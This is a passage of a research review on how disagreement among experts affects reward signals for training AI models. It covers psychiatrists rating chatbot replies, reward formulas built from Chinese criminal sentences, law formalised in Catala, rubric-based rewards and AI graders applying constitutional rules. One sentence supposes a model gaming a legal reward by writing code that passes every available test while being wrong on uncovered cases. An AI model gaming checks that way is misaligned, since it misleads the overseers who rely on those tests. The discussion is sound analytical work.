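Psychiatrists who graded chatbots' replies to distressed users agreed less than the lawyers, whose grades at least tended in the same direction. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 answers to messages from invented users, whose problems ranged from attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) to suicidal thoughts. The answers came from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together practicing with the scales and discussing their differences. Each then rated every answer alone on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best).

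| Factor | Average, A | Average, B | Average, C | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 0.087 |
| Likelihood of harm | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 | 0.161 |
| Severity of harm | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 0.186 |
| Correctness | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 | 0.204 |
| Empathy | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 0.204 |
| Relevance | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 | 0.256 |
| Actionability | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 | 0.274 |
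| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 0.295 |

Researchers commonly call an intraclass correlation below 0.40 poor, and all eight correlations are well below that. Two of the psychiatrists gave exactly the same score only about a third of the time.

The disagreements were more modest in size, with a rating typically about half a point from the average of the three. Most of the answers were fairly good, and all but two of the averages in the table are above 3.5. When answers differ little in quality, the intraclass correlation falls even if experts share a standard, as it did for the three minor offenders in the invented sentencing table. Part of the poor result is therefore due to how similar the answers were.

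Disagreement was greatest on some of the most dangerous subjects. The average distance from the mean was 0.598 points for answers about suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm, compared with 0.461 for ADHD. Jafari and colleagues put suicide and self-harm first in their summary, although answers about hallucinations rank slightly higher in their figures, at 0.602. Seven of the ten most disputed answers concerned suicide or self-harm.

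### Three outlooks and their average

Jafari and colleagues interviewed the psychiatrists afterwards and found that each had a different idea of what makes a good answer. Psychiatrist A first considered whether an answer could hurt someone, and generally passed one that avoided active harm even if it offered little else. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help. B considered a safe but cold answer a failure, because the user might close the chat and not try again. Psychiatrist C emphasized the user's culture and circumstances. A chatbot can't know these, so C wanted it to tell users explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional.

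The effect is clearest in the ratings for boundaries. C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. Of the 170 answers that A rated 4, C rated 163 as 2. A was satisfied if a chatbot suggested professional help and didn't claim to provide therapy, while C gave high marks only for an explicit reminder, which few answers contained.

A's 4 and C's 2 average to 3. On the written scale, a 4 means the chatbot states its role clearly and recommends professional care where needed. A 2 means it gives no disclaimer and strays into diagnosis or treatment. A 3 means it gives a partial disclaimer and is still slightly too directive. The average therefore describes an answer that neither psychiatrist thought they had read. A model trained to predict such averages would learn a standard that neither of them holds.

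Averaging does less damage when the average serves as a reward and the psychiatrists' demands are compatible. A chatbot could add the reminder that C wants and keep the referral that satisfies A, which would raise the average score without anyone objecting. But Jafari and colleagues warn that strict boundaries may alienate users who depend on easily available support, which is close to B's concern. If a reminder makes one user safer and drives another away, averaging gives the benefit and the harm relative weights that no psychiatrist chose. This is the conflict of values described at the start of the report, and a larger panel wouldn't remove it.

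A larger panel would give more stable averages, however. The reliability of an average of k experts follows from the reliability r of one expert:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For boundaries, r is 0.087, so the average of three psychiatrists' ratings has a reliability of only 0.22. Reaching 0.75 would take 32 psychiatrists like these. A second group of 32 would then produce similar averages, but those averages still might not match any individual psychiatrist's standard.

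### What a panel of three can show

Only one psychiatrist held each outlook, so the study can't separate the effect of an outlook from that of the person who held it, or show how common each outlook is among psychiatrists. Jafari and colleagues present the result as proof that such disagreement exists in at least one careful study, and call for replication. The psychiatrists were also interviewed after they gave their ratings, so they may have been explaining scores they had reached on other grounds. The judges who named their sentencing goals after passing sentence may have done the same.

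The ratings for harm don't fit the interviews well. On the scale Jafari and colleagues print, a 5 means no foreseeable harm, yet they read C's high scores as meaning that C saw the most danger, and treat this as part of a consistently strict outlook. If the psychiatrists used that scale, C saw the least danger of the three, and B was the strictest on harm, although A was the one who claimed to put safety first. This weakens the claim that each psychiatrist applied one coherent philosophy, but the size of their disagreement is unchanged.

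Some of the disagreement probably had a simpler cause, which is that the psychiatrists saw only one message and one reply, with no medical history or follow-up. B explained that the same reply might help one patient and harm another, and added, "I might imagine a different person than you do." A developer could reduce this kind of disagreement by describing the user more fully, without anyone having to give up a considered view.

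### Criteria that experts state and scores they give

In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested whether a developer can capture each expert's outlook by asking for it. They studied nine experts: three researchers in language technology and six people from the IT industry. The experts had scored patent-based business proposals on qualities such as technical validity, market size and innovativeness. They then described their professional background, wrote down their criteria and explained their scores for a few examples.

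The researchers adjusted a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to imitate each expert. Given only the expert's background and a few scored examples, the model matched the expert's score exactly in 20% to 39% of cases. Adding the expert's stated criteria lowered this figure for seven of the nine experts, by more than 13 percentage points in one case. Adding the explanations as well didn't reverse the drop.

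Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely partly on knowledge they can't put into words. This is plausible, but the experiment provides only indirect evidence. The experts wrote their criteria after scoring, so the criteria may describe views they formed afterward. The model may also have been too weak to use the extra text. On innovativeness, it matched the experts only about 4% of the time, less than random guessing would on a ten-point scale. This suggests that it kept giving scores the experts seldom gave.

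About three months later, the experts scored some proposals again. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 37.5% rose by one point and 25% fell by one point. This direct measure of inconsistency over time is useful because the earlier sentencing experiments never showed a judge the same file twice. However, Lin and colleagues don't report how many proposals the experts rescored. The three percentages are all multiples of one-eighth, so there may have been as few as eight scores. A shift of one point is also small.

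### What changes agreement

Some clinicians agree with each other much more than the three psychiatrists did. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, had six clinicians rate 90 conversations between chatbots and simulated users, many of whom were at risk of suicide. Three clinicians rated each conversation on five aspects, such as whether the chatbot noticed signs of risk and whether it guided the user to human help. Their answers to 30 specific items determined whether each aspect counted as best practice, suboptimal, potentially very harmful or not relevant.

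The clinicians' agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance like kappa but can handle more than two raters. Two clinicians drawn at random gave the same rating 83% of the time. When they disagreed, the most common split was between best practice and high potential for harm. The form makes such splits likely because a single harmful item gives the whole aspect the worst rating. Two clinicians who agree about nearly everything in a conversation can still give it opposite labels if they differ on whether the chatbot asked clearly enough about suicidal thoughts.

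The clinicians' agreement may not be due to the detailed form, because other things differed too. The clinicians read whole conversations, so they knew more about the user. They all worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test, and had trained together. They also received feedback after every 30 conversations, although agreement did not rise (it was 0.81 after the first set and 0.77 over all three). Jafari and colleagues argue that long training can make experts conform to one another, in which case high agreement is no longer evidence of independent judgment. The same doubt applies to the restaurant inspectors who discussed their differences after joint visits.

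*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence for specific questions. The researchers worked with psychologists and psychiatrists to write seven yes-or-no questions about chatbots' replies to users with delusions or hallucinations. The questions include whether the reply fails to suggest professional help and whether it validates the delusion. Two raters without clinical training answered all seven questions for 64 replies and agreed with a kappa of 0.80.

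People without clinical training agreed very well, which suggests that most of the clinical judgment had gone into writing the questions. One question marks a chatbot down if it challenges the user's delusion, and another if it gives any advice beyond seeking professional help. Reese and colleagues note that guidelines for clinicians encourage patients to re-examine their beliefs, so some psychiatrists might reject the question about challenging. A and C's disagreement about boundaries was over whether a chatbot had to say it was an AI, but they would have had little trouble agreeing on whether it had said so.

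Even among yes-or-no questions, some are much harder to grade than others. Reese and colleagues compared the majority vote of three AI graders with the raters' agreed answers. Agreement (kappa) was 0.97 on whether the chatbot had failed to suggest professional help, but only 0.34 on whether it had embellished the delusion, which is harder to define.

Written rules have a similar effect in legal examinations. Nagl reports that in a German mock examination, marks for the same script differed by 5.25 points among graders without a marking scheme and by 2.94 points among graders with one. Agreement among three Thai bar examiners was 0.36 overall and 0.75 where the grading regulation was explicit. Nagl adds that coarser labels raise agreement partly by discarding information. If the psychiatrists had marked every answer only as acceptable or unacceptable, they might have agreed more often, but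 a 3 and a 5 could have received the same label.

How much experts agree depends on what they are asked to judge, even when the experts and the method stay the same. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated the emotional support in 60 AI replies. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.80 for how far a reply soothed the user, 0.69 for how far it reframed the problem and 0.40 for how far it endorsed what the user had said. The last figure is very uncertain because there were so few replies, and its confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.64. But the order is what we would expect if people find it easier to recognize a soothing tone than to decide how far a chatbot should side with its user.

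A developer can therefore raise agreement considerably by replacing a broad question with several narrow ones, but whoever writes the narrow questions then settles much of the dispute before any expert reads an answer. The developer could estimate how much by having two groups of experts write criteria separately, then applying both lists to the same answers. If the two lists lead to different verdicts, high agreement among graders using either list is weak evidence that the labels are right.

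## Court judgments and formalised law as rewards

Hiring lawyers or psychiatrists to grade answers is slow and expensive. Courts publish huge numbers of decisions, each made by someone with legal authority over the dispute. Some researchers have therefore tried to turn these decisions into a reward. Others want to translate the law itself into code so that a program can compute the right answer.

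### Court opinions as reward data

In an early paper, *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries*, Nay (2023) argued that nobody can list in advance everything an AI system should and shouldn't do for its user. Nay proposed that a model could instead learn what loyal service requires from court decisions about fiduciaries, people such as trustees and investment advisers who must act in another person's interest. Courts have judged the conduct of fiduciaries in a great many situations.

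To build the data, Nay selected the 1,000 US opinions from 2018 to 2022 that discussed fiduciary duty most extensively. OpenAI's model text-davinci-003 then rewrote each opinion as a series of steps. Each step describes a situation, an action and a "legal reward", which is positive, negative or unsure depending on how the court viewed the action. In one example, the legal reward is negative for a bank that left members of its retirement plan in expensive funds when cheaper versions of the same funds existed. Just over 500 opinions passed a quality filter.

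When text-davinci-003 was given only the situation and the action, it predicted the legal reward correctly 78% of the time, compared with about 50% for always giving the same answer. This result is hard to interpret because the same model had generated the labels, and paralegals had not yet finished checking them. Several steps in the bank example describe what the plaintiffs alleged, and a court that lets a claim go ahead hasn't found that the allegation is true. Nay left the "unsure" steps out of the test, which removed the actions on which the court had taken no clear view. Nay proposed reinforcement learning on this data but didn't carry it out.

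### A reward built from criminal judgments

*JPO* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has since applied this kind of training to Chinese criminal judgments, using a method called Juris Policy Optimization. The model reads a short account of the facts and names the applicable articles of the criminal law, the charge and the sentence. The cases come from a public database and date from 2024 to 2026. Each has one defendant, and nearly all involve a single charge.

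Training had two stages. A large model first read the facts and the court's judgment and wrote an explanation in four steps, covering the facts, the articles, the charge and the sentence. Smaller models learned to imitate these explanations on about 240,000 cases. They then went through reinforcement learning on 9,691 cases, giving five answers to each one, with this reward:

total reward = 0.75 × legal accuracy + 0.0625 × structure + 0.1875 × consistency

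The structure score checks that all four steps are present and long enough. Legal accuracy combines a check of the answer's layout with separate scores for the articles, the charge and the sentence. For articles, the score is the share of the model's citations that are correct multiplied by the share of the court's articles that the model found. If the court applied one article and the model cites that article and another, the score is 1/2 × 1 = 0.5. Charges work the same way. The sentence has its own formula:

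sentence reward = exp(−3 × |predicted sentence − actual sentence| / actual sentence)

A prediction of 10 months for a 12-month sentence is off by a sixth, so its reward is exp(−3 × 1/6), or about 0.61. Kang and colleagues used the coefficient of 3 in both training and testing.

The consistency score averages three measures. A simple classifier estimates whether the words in the facts support the cited articles, a table shows which articles go with which charges, and a formula compares the predicted sentence with past sentences for the same charge. None of these measures uses the court's decision in the case being scored.

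The table gives the results for one model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,396 new cases. For articles and charges, it shows F1, a standard measure that is 1 when the model names exactly the ones the court named. For sentences, it shows the average score from the sentence formula.

| Stage of training | Articles | Charge | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.618 | 0.573 | 0.211 |
| After imitation | 0.893 | 0.871 | 0.422 |
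| After reinforcement learning | 0.937 | 0.928 | 0.551 |

Reinforcement learning improved the sentence score most, but that score is still far below the other two. The sentence formula gives odd results when judges disagree, which affects both what the model learns and what a score of 0.551 means. The low score therefore may not mean that the model has learned little about sentencing.

### Twelve months or twenty-four

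Suppose two judges are equally likely to hear a case, and one would give a sentence of 12 months and the other 24. The table shows the reward for each of three predictions.

| Prediction | If the court gives 12 months | If the court gives 24 months | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| 18 months | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| 24 months | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.52 |

The model gets the most reward by predicting the lenient judge's sentence, because the formula divides the error by the actual sentence. Predicting 12 months when the court gives 24 is a 50% error, while predicting 24 when the court gives 12 is a 100% error. Predicting 12 months therefore gets a higher reward on average, even if 54% of judges would give 24. The formula can favor a minority's sentence, whereas a reward for exact matches favors the most common one.

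The compromise of 18 months does worst because the reward drops steeply close to the actual sentence and more slowly further away. As the prediction rises from 12 months, it quickly loses the reward for matching the lenient judge and at first gains little from approaching the severe one. Between the two sentences, the average reward combines two convex curves (curves that sag in the middle), so it is always highest at one end. This holds for any two sentences and any positive coefficient in place of 3.

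This has some merit, since neither judge would have given 18 months. But nobody decided that the lenient judge was right. The preference for leniency comes from the choice of denominator, and another reasonable formula would remove it. In *Equality before the Law*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021) trained models to predict Chinese prison terms by minimizing the squared difference between the logarithms of the predicted and actual sentences. That measure treats doubling a sentence and halving it as equal errors, and the best prediction in this example would be about 17 months.

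The result also depends on how the judges' sentences are spread. If five judges would give 12, 15, 18, 21 and 24 months, the best prediction under Kang and colleagues' formula is 18 months, which earns an average reward of 0.58. A compromise prediction loses the most reward when judges fall into two camps, which is also when a developer would most want to know about the split.

### The pull toward the usual sentence

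The consistency score affects sentences in a different way. For each charge, Kang and colleagues fitted a bell curve to the sentences in the training data. A prediction scores 1 if it equals the average sentence for the charge, and less the further it is from that average:

charge-to-sentence score = exp(−(predicted sentence − average)² / (2 × variance))

Suppose the average sentence for a charge is 12 months and the standard deviation is 6. A prediction of 24 months then scores exp(−2), or 0.14, even if the court gave exactly 24 months.

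This score makes up a sixteenth of the total reward. If the four parts of legal accuracy count equally, the sentence reward makes up three sixteenths. In the example with two possible sentences, predicting 24 months would then have a higher expected reward only if more than about 72% of judges would give 24. Without the charge-to-sentence score, the threshold is 55%.

Kang and colleagues also use the score to decide how strongly to reinforce each part of an answer. When the predicted sentence is unusual for the charge, the sentencing step tends to be reinforced less if the whole answer did well and penalised more if it did badly.

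The pull toward the average improves predictions. Removing the charge-to-sentence score lowered the sentence score of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, from 0.536 to 0.497. A forecaster with incomplete information usually does better by staying near the average. But a defendant with an unusual case needs the court to depart from the average, and critics of the US sentencing guidelines similarly complained that they made sentences too uniform. Kang and colleagues describe the score as a signal of statistical plausibility, not as a model of how courts ought to sentence.

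Across the whole data set, the average sentence is 14 months and the median is 7, because a few long sentences raise the average. If sentences for a single charge are skewed in the same way, the score pushes predictions toward an average that is longer than the sentence most defendants received.

However, the trained model responds to the facts of a case rather than only repeating averages. Kang and colleagues' legal collaborators changed one decisive fact in each of 500 cases, such as the quantity of drugs or the severity of an injury. After reinforcement learning, the 7B model changed its answer in the legally expected direction 83% of the time, up from 61% before.

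### Why sentences score lower than charges

Part of the gap comes from the scoring. A model gets full marks for naming the right charge but 0.55 for a sentence that is off by 20%. For the 7B model after imitation, lowering the coefficient in the test formula from 3 to 1 raises the sentence score from 0.422 to 0.657 on the same predictions. This is still well below its 0.871 for charges, so the formula probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

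Expert ratings also suggest that the formula exaggerates the gap. Three legal experts marked each step of the model's reasoning as satisfactory or not in 800 cases. They accepted the sentencing step 70% of the time and the charge step 77%. Presumably they accepted many sentences that differed from the court's, as we would expect if the law allows a range. This evidence is indirect because the experts rated the reasoning, not the number of months. Their agreement was good (kappa = 0.73), but that figure also covers an untrained model's answers, and experts easily agree that very poor answers are poor.

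Missing facts explain some of the errors. In one published case, a man pushed his neighbor during an argument about drainage pipes, and the neighbor fell and broke a leg. The court sentenced the man to 12 months. The model started from about a year, then reduced the sentence to 10 months for a voluntary surrender that the facts it was given don't mention. It still received a reward of 0.61, the same as if it had reached 10 months through sound reasoning. The case descriptions given to the model are short, averaging 217 tokens (words or parts of words), so the judge often knew things that the model had to guess.

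The model may also lack some of the relevant law. *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a fraud case in which the sentence depended on whether 50,000 yuan was a "huge" amount. National law set a range of three to ten years if it was, and a maximum of three years if it wasn't. Rules issued by the high court of Hunan province classed 50,000 yuan as "huge", and the defendant received three years. An earlier system that didn't use those rules recommended one to two years.

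Chen and colleagues used group relative policy optimization (GRPO) to train a model that can search statutes, legal books, past judgments and 200 local sentencing guidelines. Four-fifths of the reward is all-or-nothing and depends on whether the predicted sentence falls in the same one of ten intervals as the court's. If the court gave 8 months, a prediction of 10 months gets none of this part, because the boundary between intervals is at 9 months. An AI grader determines the other fifth by assessing how well the model identified the factors relevant to the sentence.

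On CAIL2018, a large set of older Chinese judgments, the model chose the right interval in 46.2% of cases, compared with 41.8% for the same base model with ordinary fine-tuning. In a separate test partway through training, accuracy was 38.4% with all the legal sources and 35.1% with statutes alone. Local rules seem to help, but more than half of the predictions were still wrong. The AI-graded part of the reward is also subject to disagreement, since three legal experts' ratings of the same lists of factors correlated at only about 0.64.

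The remaining explanation is that judges exercise discretion, and the evidence for this comes from statistical models of judges. Wang and colleagues trained a separate model on judgments from each of seven Chinese regions and used all seven to predict sentences for the same cases. The predictions differed much more than those of models trained separately on male and female defendants. For two similar thefts of phones worth 4,000 yuan, courts in different regions gave sentences of six months and nine months. Some of this variation may be lawful, because provinces set their own thresholds, as Hunan does for fraud. Wang and colleagues also found in a simulation that predictions from models trained on different data differ slightly even when the judgments are consistent.

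*The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) studied French appeal rulings on where children should live after their parents separate. French law lists factors for the judge to consider but doesn't specify their weights. The best models trained on a single judge's rulings reached an F1 of 92.85%, compared with 82.63% for a model trained on many judges' rulings, which had 20 to 100 times as much data. Knowing the judge therefore seems to help even when the facts are available. But the gap may not reflect disagreement between judges. A judge who nearly always chooses the mother is easy to predict even if colleagues would decide those cases the same way, and judges in different courts may see different kinds of families.

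These results don't show the highest average score a model could reach on Kang and colleagues' cases, because each case has only one judgment. If every case were like the example of 12 and 24 months, the maximum would be 0.61, and a score of 0.551 would be close to it. If judges nearly always agreed, the maximum would be near 1 and the model would have much left to learn. The results show only that the maximum is at least about 0.56, since one version of the model scored 0.558.

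A single recorded verdict can hide a great deal of disagreement between judges. Manchanda and colleagues estimate that two of the Texas magistrates they studied would disagree on 94% of defendants aged 24 or younger. Kang and colleagues could estimate the ceiling on the sentence score by asking several judges to sentence a few hundred of the test cases independently, as researchers did with federal judges in the 1970s. Until someone does this, further gains in the score will be hard to interpret, because a model may be learning either to sentence better or to guess which kind of judge heard the case.

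### Verdicts that a program can work out

If the rules are written in a formal language, a program can derive the verdict from them, and the reward no longer depends on what one judge decided. *NormWorlds-CF* (Zhang, 2026) tested this approach in small invented worlds. In one, apprentices may not enter an archive, but people on an emergency rescue may, and the rescue rule takes priority. Alice is an apprentice on an emergency rescue, so the program returns "permitted". Without the emergency, it returns "forbidden". If both rules apply but neither has priority, it returns "conflict unresolved".

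In Zhang's worlds, a model can earn a reward for recognizing that the rules don't settle the question. Court records have no equivalent answer, because a court has to decide for one side.

Zhang first trained models on worked examples and tested whether they could give the verdict, prove it by citing the decisive rules, and falsify a wrong answer, meaning reject it and identify its mistake.

| What the training examples contained | Verdict | Proof | Falsification |
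|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Verdicts and proofs | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Verdicts, proofs and falsifications | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

A model can therefore give perfect verdicts without being able to explain why the alternatives are wrong, which is a concern for anyone training on court outcomes. The zero scores overstate the failure, though, because the models had never practiced falsification and still got some parts of the required answer right.

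Zhang then compared three rewards in reinforcement learning. The model saw two versions of a world, one of them with an edited rule or fact, and had to say what had changed. A reward that checked only the model's answer on whether the verdict had changed raised accuracy on that question to 74%, compared with 61% for an all-or-nothing reward that required a complete and exact answer. But the model trained on verdicts became worse at telling edits that matter from edits that don't, confusing them 30% of the time, compared with 21% under the all-or-nothing reward. Zhang's preferred reward gave partial credit for each correct part of the answer and did well on both measures, with 75% accuracy on verdict changes and a 22% confusion rate.

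Partial credit also gave the model more to learn from. Under the all-or-nothing reward, 44% of groups had the same reward for every answer within the group, so GRPO had no reward differences to learn from. With partial credit, this happened in 11% of groups.

The gains were limited to familiar kinds of problems. On new rule structures, a smaller model identified the type of edit 26% of the time under both the all-or-nothing and the partial-credit reward, about the same as guessing among four options. The worlds also leave out most of what lawyers argue about. For example, the program starts with the fact that Alice is on an emergency rescue, whereas the parties in court might dispute whether it was an emergency. Zhang presents the worlds as a laboratory, not as a substitute for legal expertise.

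### Translating real law into code

*Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) proposes something similar for real statutes. A language model would translate the law into an extended version of Catala, a programming language designed for legal rules and their exceptions. A small program would then check the translation, which would earn full reward if it was valid and passed its tests, partial reward if it was valid but failed them, and no reward if it was invalid. The reward would train the model to formalize law, and the program the model wrote would produce the verdicts.

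Formalised law could work well as a reward for questions with a fixed method. Under German law, for example, a one-month period that begins with an event on 31 January 2026 would end on 28 February, the last day of the month. Because that is a Saturday, the deadline moves to Monday 2 March. Competent lawyers should agree on this date, and missed deadlines are a common cause of malpractice claims.

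Heydari and Leowald claim much less for questions of judgment. The US Congress can regulate activities that substantially affect commerce between states, and courts consider five factors, including whether the activity is economic in nature. The checking program would check that the model addressed every factor in the right order without contradicting itself. The model would still decide whether the activity was economic, so two analyses with opposite conclusions could both pass. This fits Hart's view that the law sometimes permits either verdict. But the program couldn't distinguish a defensible answer on a factor from an absurd one, so it would also pass verdicts that the law doesn't permit.

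They reply that precedent steadily reduces the room for judgment. After the Supreme Court's decision in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), for example, courts must treat growing marijuana for personal medical use as economic activity. But one of their footnotes shows that a seemingly settled answer can be overturned. In 1992 a federal appeals court held that a floating construction platform was not a vessel. The court later treated that ruling as settling the status of a dredge, and the Supreme Court reversed the later decision in 2005. A program based on the 1992 precedent would have certified the wrong answer without indicating any uncertainty.

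Translating law into code also involves interpretation. Nay describes an experiment in which 52 programmers each wrote code to enforce simple speed limits. When the researchers ran the programs on the same driving data, the number of tickets varied significantly. Heydari and Leowald accept that a program may encode the wrong rule, and they suggest testing it against legal commentaries and having experts review the code beside the statute. Those commentaries and reviews are expert judgments too, so experts can disagree at this stage as well. Heydari and Leowald also call the reward impossible to game "in the relevant sense", but a model could write a program that passes every available test and is wrong about cases the tests don't cover.

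Nobody has yet shown that the full system works. Heydari and Leowald say they haven't compared it with existing legal AI, and they rely mainly on the success of similar methods in mathematics. They also cite an experiment in which GPT-4.1 translated French tax law into Catala. In that experiment, 88.8% of the code was syntactically valid, but valid syntax doesn't guarantee that the code stated the law correctly.

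Formalized law would also do little to determine the sentence for the man who pushed his neighbor. The maximum for that kind of injury is three years, so a program could reject a sentence of 40 months, but it would accept both 12 months and 24 months.

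## Written principles and rubrics applied by AI graders

Formalized law works only where someone can state a rule precisely enough for a program to compute the answer. Elsewhere, developers often write the standard in ordinary English and have an AI grader apply it. The standard may be a rubric for a single question or a list of general principles, such as Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. Experts don't have to read each answer, and the same text applies to every case, which was also the aim of the federal sentencing guidelines. But experts can disagree about what the text should require, and different graders can interpret it differently.

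### From a rubric to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, start with a question and a reference answer written by an expert or a stronger model. A language model turns the reference answer into a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria, each of which a grader can check separately with a yes or no. It also labels each criterion, and each label carries a fixed weight: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for a pitfall. The pitfalls describe what a good answer avoids, so an answer earns those points by not making the mistake. The reward is then:

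reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

In this invented example, a user tells a chatbot that they can't sleep and feel hopeless, and a grader checks two replies against four criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Reply 1 | Reply 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about suicidal thoughts (essential) | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Avoids giving a diagnosis (pitfall) | 0.9 | No | Yes |
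| Recommends professional help (important) | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Acknowledges the user's distress (optional) | 0.3 | Yes | Yes |
| Reward | | 2.0 / 2.9 = 0.69 | 1.9 / 2.9 = 0.66 |

Psychiatrists might disagree about whether it is worse to diagnose a stranger or to leave out the question about suicide. The weights put one reply ahead of the other by 0.1, and raising the pitfall weight from 0.9 to 1.1 would reverse the order. Even a small margin can have a large effect on training, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If these were the only two replies in the group, their advantages would be +1 and −1 however close the rewards were.

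Gunjal and colleagues also tried a version in which the grader reads the whole rubric and gives one rating from 1 to 10. This worked better overall, but nobody can inspect how the grader weighs the criteria.

One copy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, was trained on about 20,000 medical questions and another on about 20,000 science questions. On HealthBench, a test that uses physicians' rubrics to score answers in health conversations, the best version trained with rubrics scored up to 31% higher than a model trained on a grader's ratings without a rubric. The gain was up to 7% on a set of difficult science questions.

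Much of this improvement seems to come from the reference answers. In a further test on HealthBench, a model trained on ratings made without a rubric or reference answer scored 23.9%, and one whose grader saw only the reference answer scored 31.7%. The score was 35.9% with rubrics generated from reference answers, 34.8% with rubrics written by people, and 32.0% with rubrics generated without reference answers. A rubric generated from a reference answer is therefore a more detailed single-answer label. It divides one answer into criteria, and a second expert's answer might have produced different ones.

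Experts can also write the criteria themselves, as they did for *PRBench* (2025), a test of financial and legal reasoning. They gave each criterion a weight between −10 and 10, and agreement between experts on the validity of the rubrics was 93.9%. However, two lawyers can both accept a criterion as valid even if one would have given it a weight of 3 and the other 9, or if neither would have thought of it.

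### Principles that conflict or don't apply

General principles leave more to the grader's judgment than rubrics do. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tired user who asks a chatbot for health advice. The chatbot should be accurate, refer the user to experts and reduce anxiety. All three aims are reasonable, but the best reply depends on how the grader ranks them. Buyl and colleagues compare this freedom to the judicial discretion that Hart and Dworkin argued about.

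Buyl and colleagues sorted pairs of answers in two safety data sets by whether the relevant principles all favored the same answer, conflicted, or had no bearing on the choice. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) notes that the last two cases were more common than one might assume. Even when the principles agreed, human annotators sometimes chose the other answer. Buyl and colleagues call this arbitrary discretion, while *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* describes it as misreading or ignoring the text.

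GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed significantly from the human annotators in how they applied the principles. Replacing the annotators with an AI grader would therefore change which priorities determine the judgments in hard cases.

### How differently graders read the same rule

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) measured how often models disagree when they apply the same rule. They rewrote 56 principles from Claude's constitution as rules and asked five open models whether the responses in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For two of them, one about universal equality and the other about desiring only humanity's benefit, at least one model dissented in more than 85%.

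Their measure of disagreement is entropy:

entropy = −Σ P(verdict) × log₂ P(verdict)

Here P is the share of graders who give each verdict. For a yes-or-no question, entropy is 0 if all graders agree and 1 if they split evenly. With five graders, it is 0.72 if one dissents and 0.97 if they split three to two.

Courts reduce such disagreement partly through shared methods of interpretation, and He and colleagues turned twelve of these into instructions for the graders. One instruction told the graders to read the rule narrowly and keep to its words, as a textualist judge would. Another told them to read it broadly, based on its purpose. The other ten came from more specific maxims that lawyers use to interpret statutes.

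He and colleagues tested twelve instructions on 5,000 conversations, using the five most disputed rules and giving all five graders the same instruction each time. For each rule, disagreement was highest or nearly highest when the graders had no instruction. For some rules, many of the instructions reduced disagreement, but only a few did for the rule about humanity's benefit.

The drawback of this consistency is that different instructions can lead to opposite verdicts on the same conversation, so whoever chooses the instruction decides those cases. Omitting the instruction still favors some readings, since without one the five models leaned toward broad readings on average and toward narrow ones for a few rules.

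He and colleagues also tried rewriting the rules. They had one model, Qwen2.5-32B, apply each rule under all twelve instructions, which gave them twelve simulated readers. A second model then proposed ten new wordings at a time. The researchers kept the wording with the lowest average entropy on a set of disputed conversations and repeated the process until the gain fell below 0.01. In another version, they trained the rewriting model with GRPO and this reward, in which β sets the importance of staying close to the original text:

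reward = (1 − β) × (1 − average entropy) + β × similarity to the original wording

The table shows the best revisions of five rules, tested on 5,000 new conversations.

| What the original rule required of a response | What the revised rule requires | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Discourage and oppose" torture and slavery | "Not promote or condone" them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| "Respect" privacy, family and property | "Not infringe upon" them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
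| "Respect" freedom of thought and religion | Contain nothing that "violates" it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| "Minimize" overall threats to humanity | "Prioritize actions that reduce" global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| "Minimize" long-term risks for humanity | "Prioritize actions that reduce" them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Entropy fell by 72% to 95%. Seven people compared the old and new wordings, and for each of these revisions, most saw no substantial change in meaning.

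The first three revisions, however, replace a duty to do something with a duty not to do something. A chatbot that supplies a cake recipe neither opposes nor condones torture, so it complies with the new rule. Most everyday conversations clearly comply for the same reason, which probably explains much of the fall in entropy. But a drafter who wanted chatbots to speak out against torture would find that the new rule no longer requires it. He et al. acknowledge that greater consistency doesn't guarantee that a rule still reflects its author's intent. The twelve readers were also one model following different instructions, so the result doesn't show that twelve lawyers would agree on the new wording.

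### Three graders and OpenAI's specification

OpenAI publishes a detailed document, the Model Spec, on how its models should behave. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, tested whether AI graders agree on which responses comply with it. They generated more than 300,000 requests that force a model to choose between two values, such as following the user's instructions and giving sound business advice. Three graders then read the full specification and assessed 5,000 responses from OpenAI's models.

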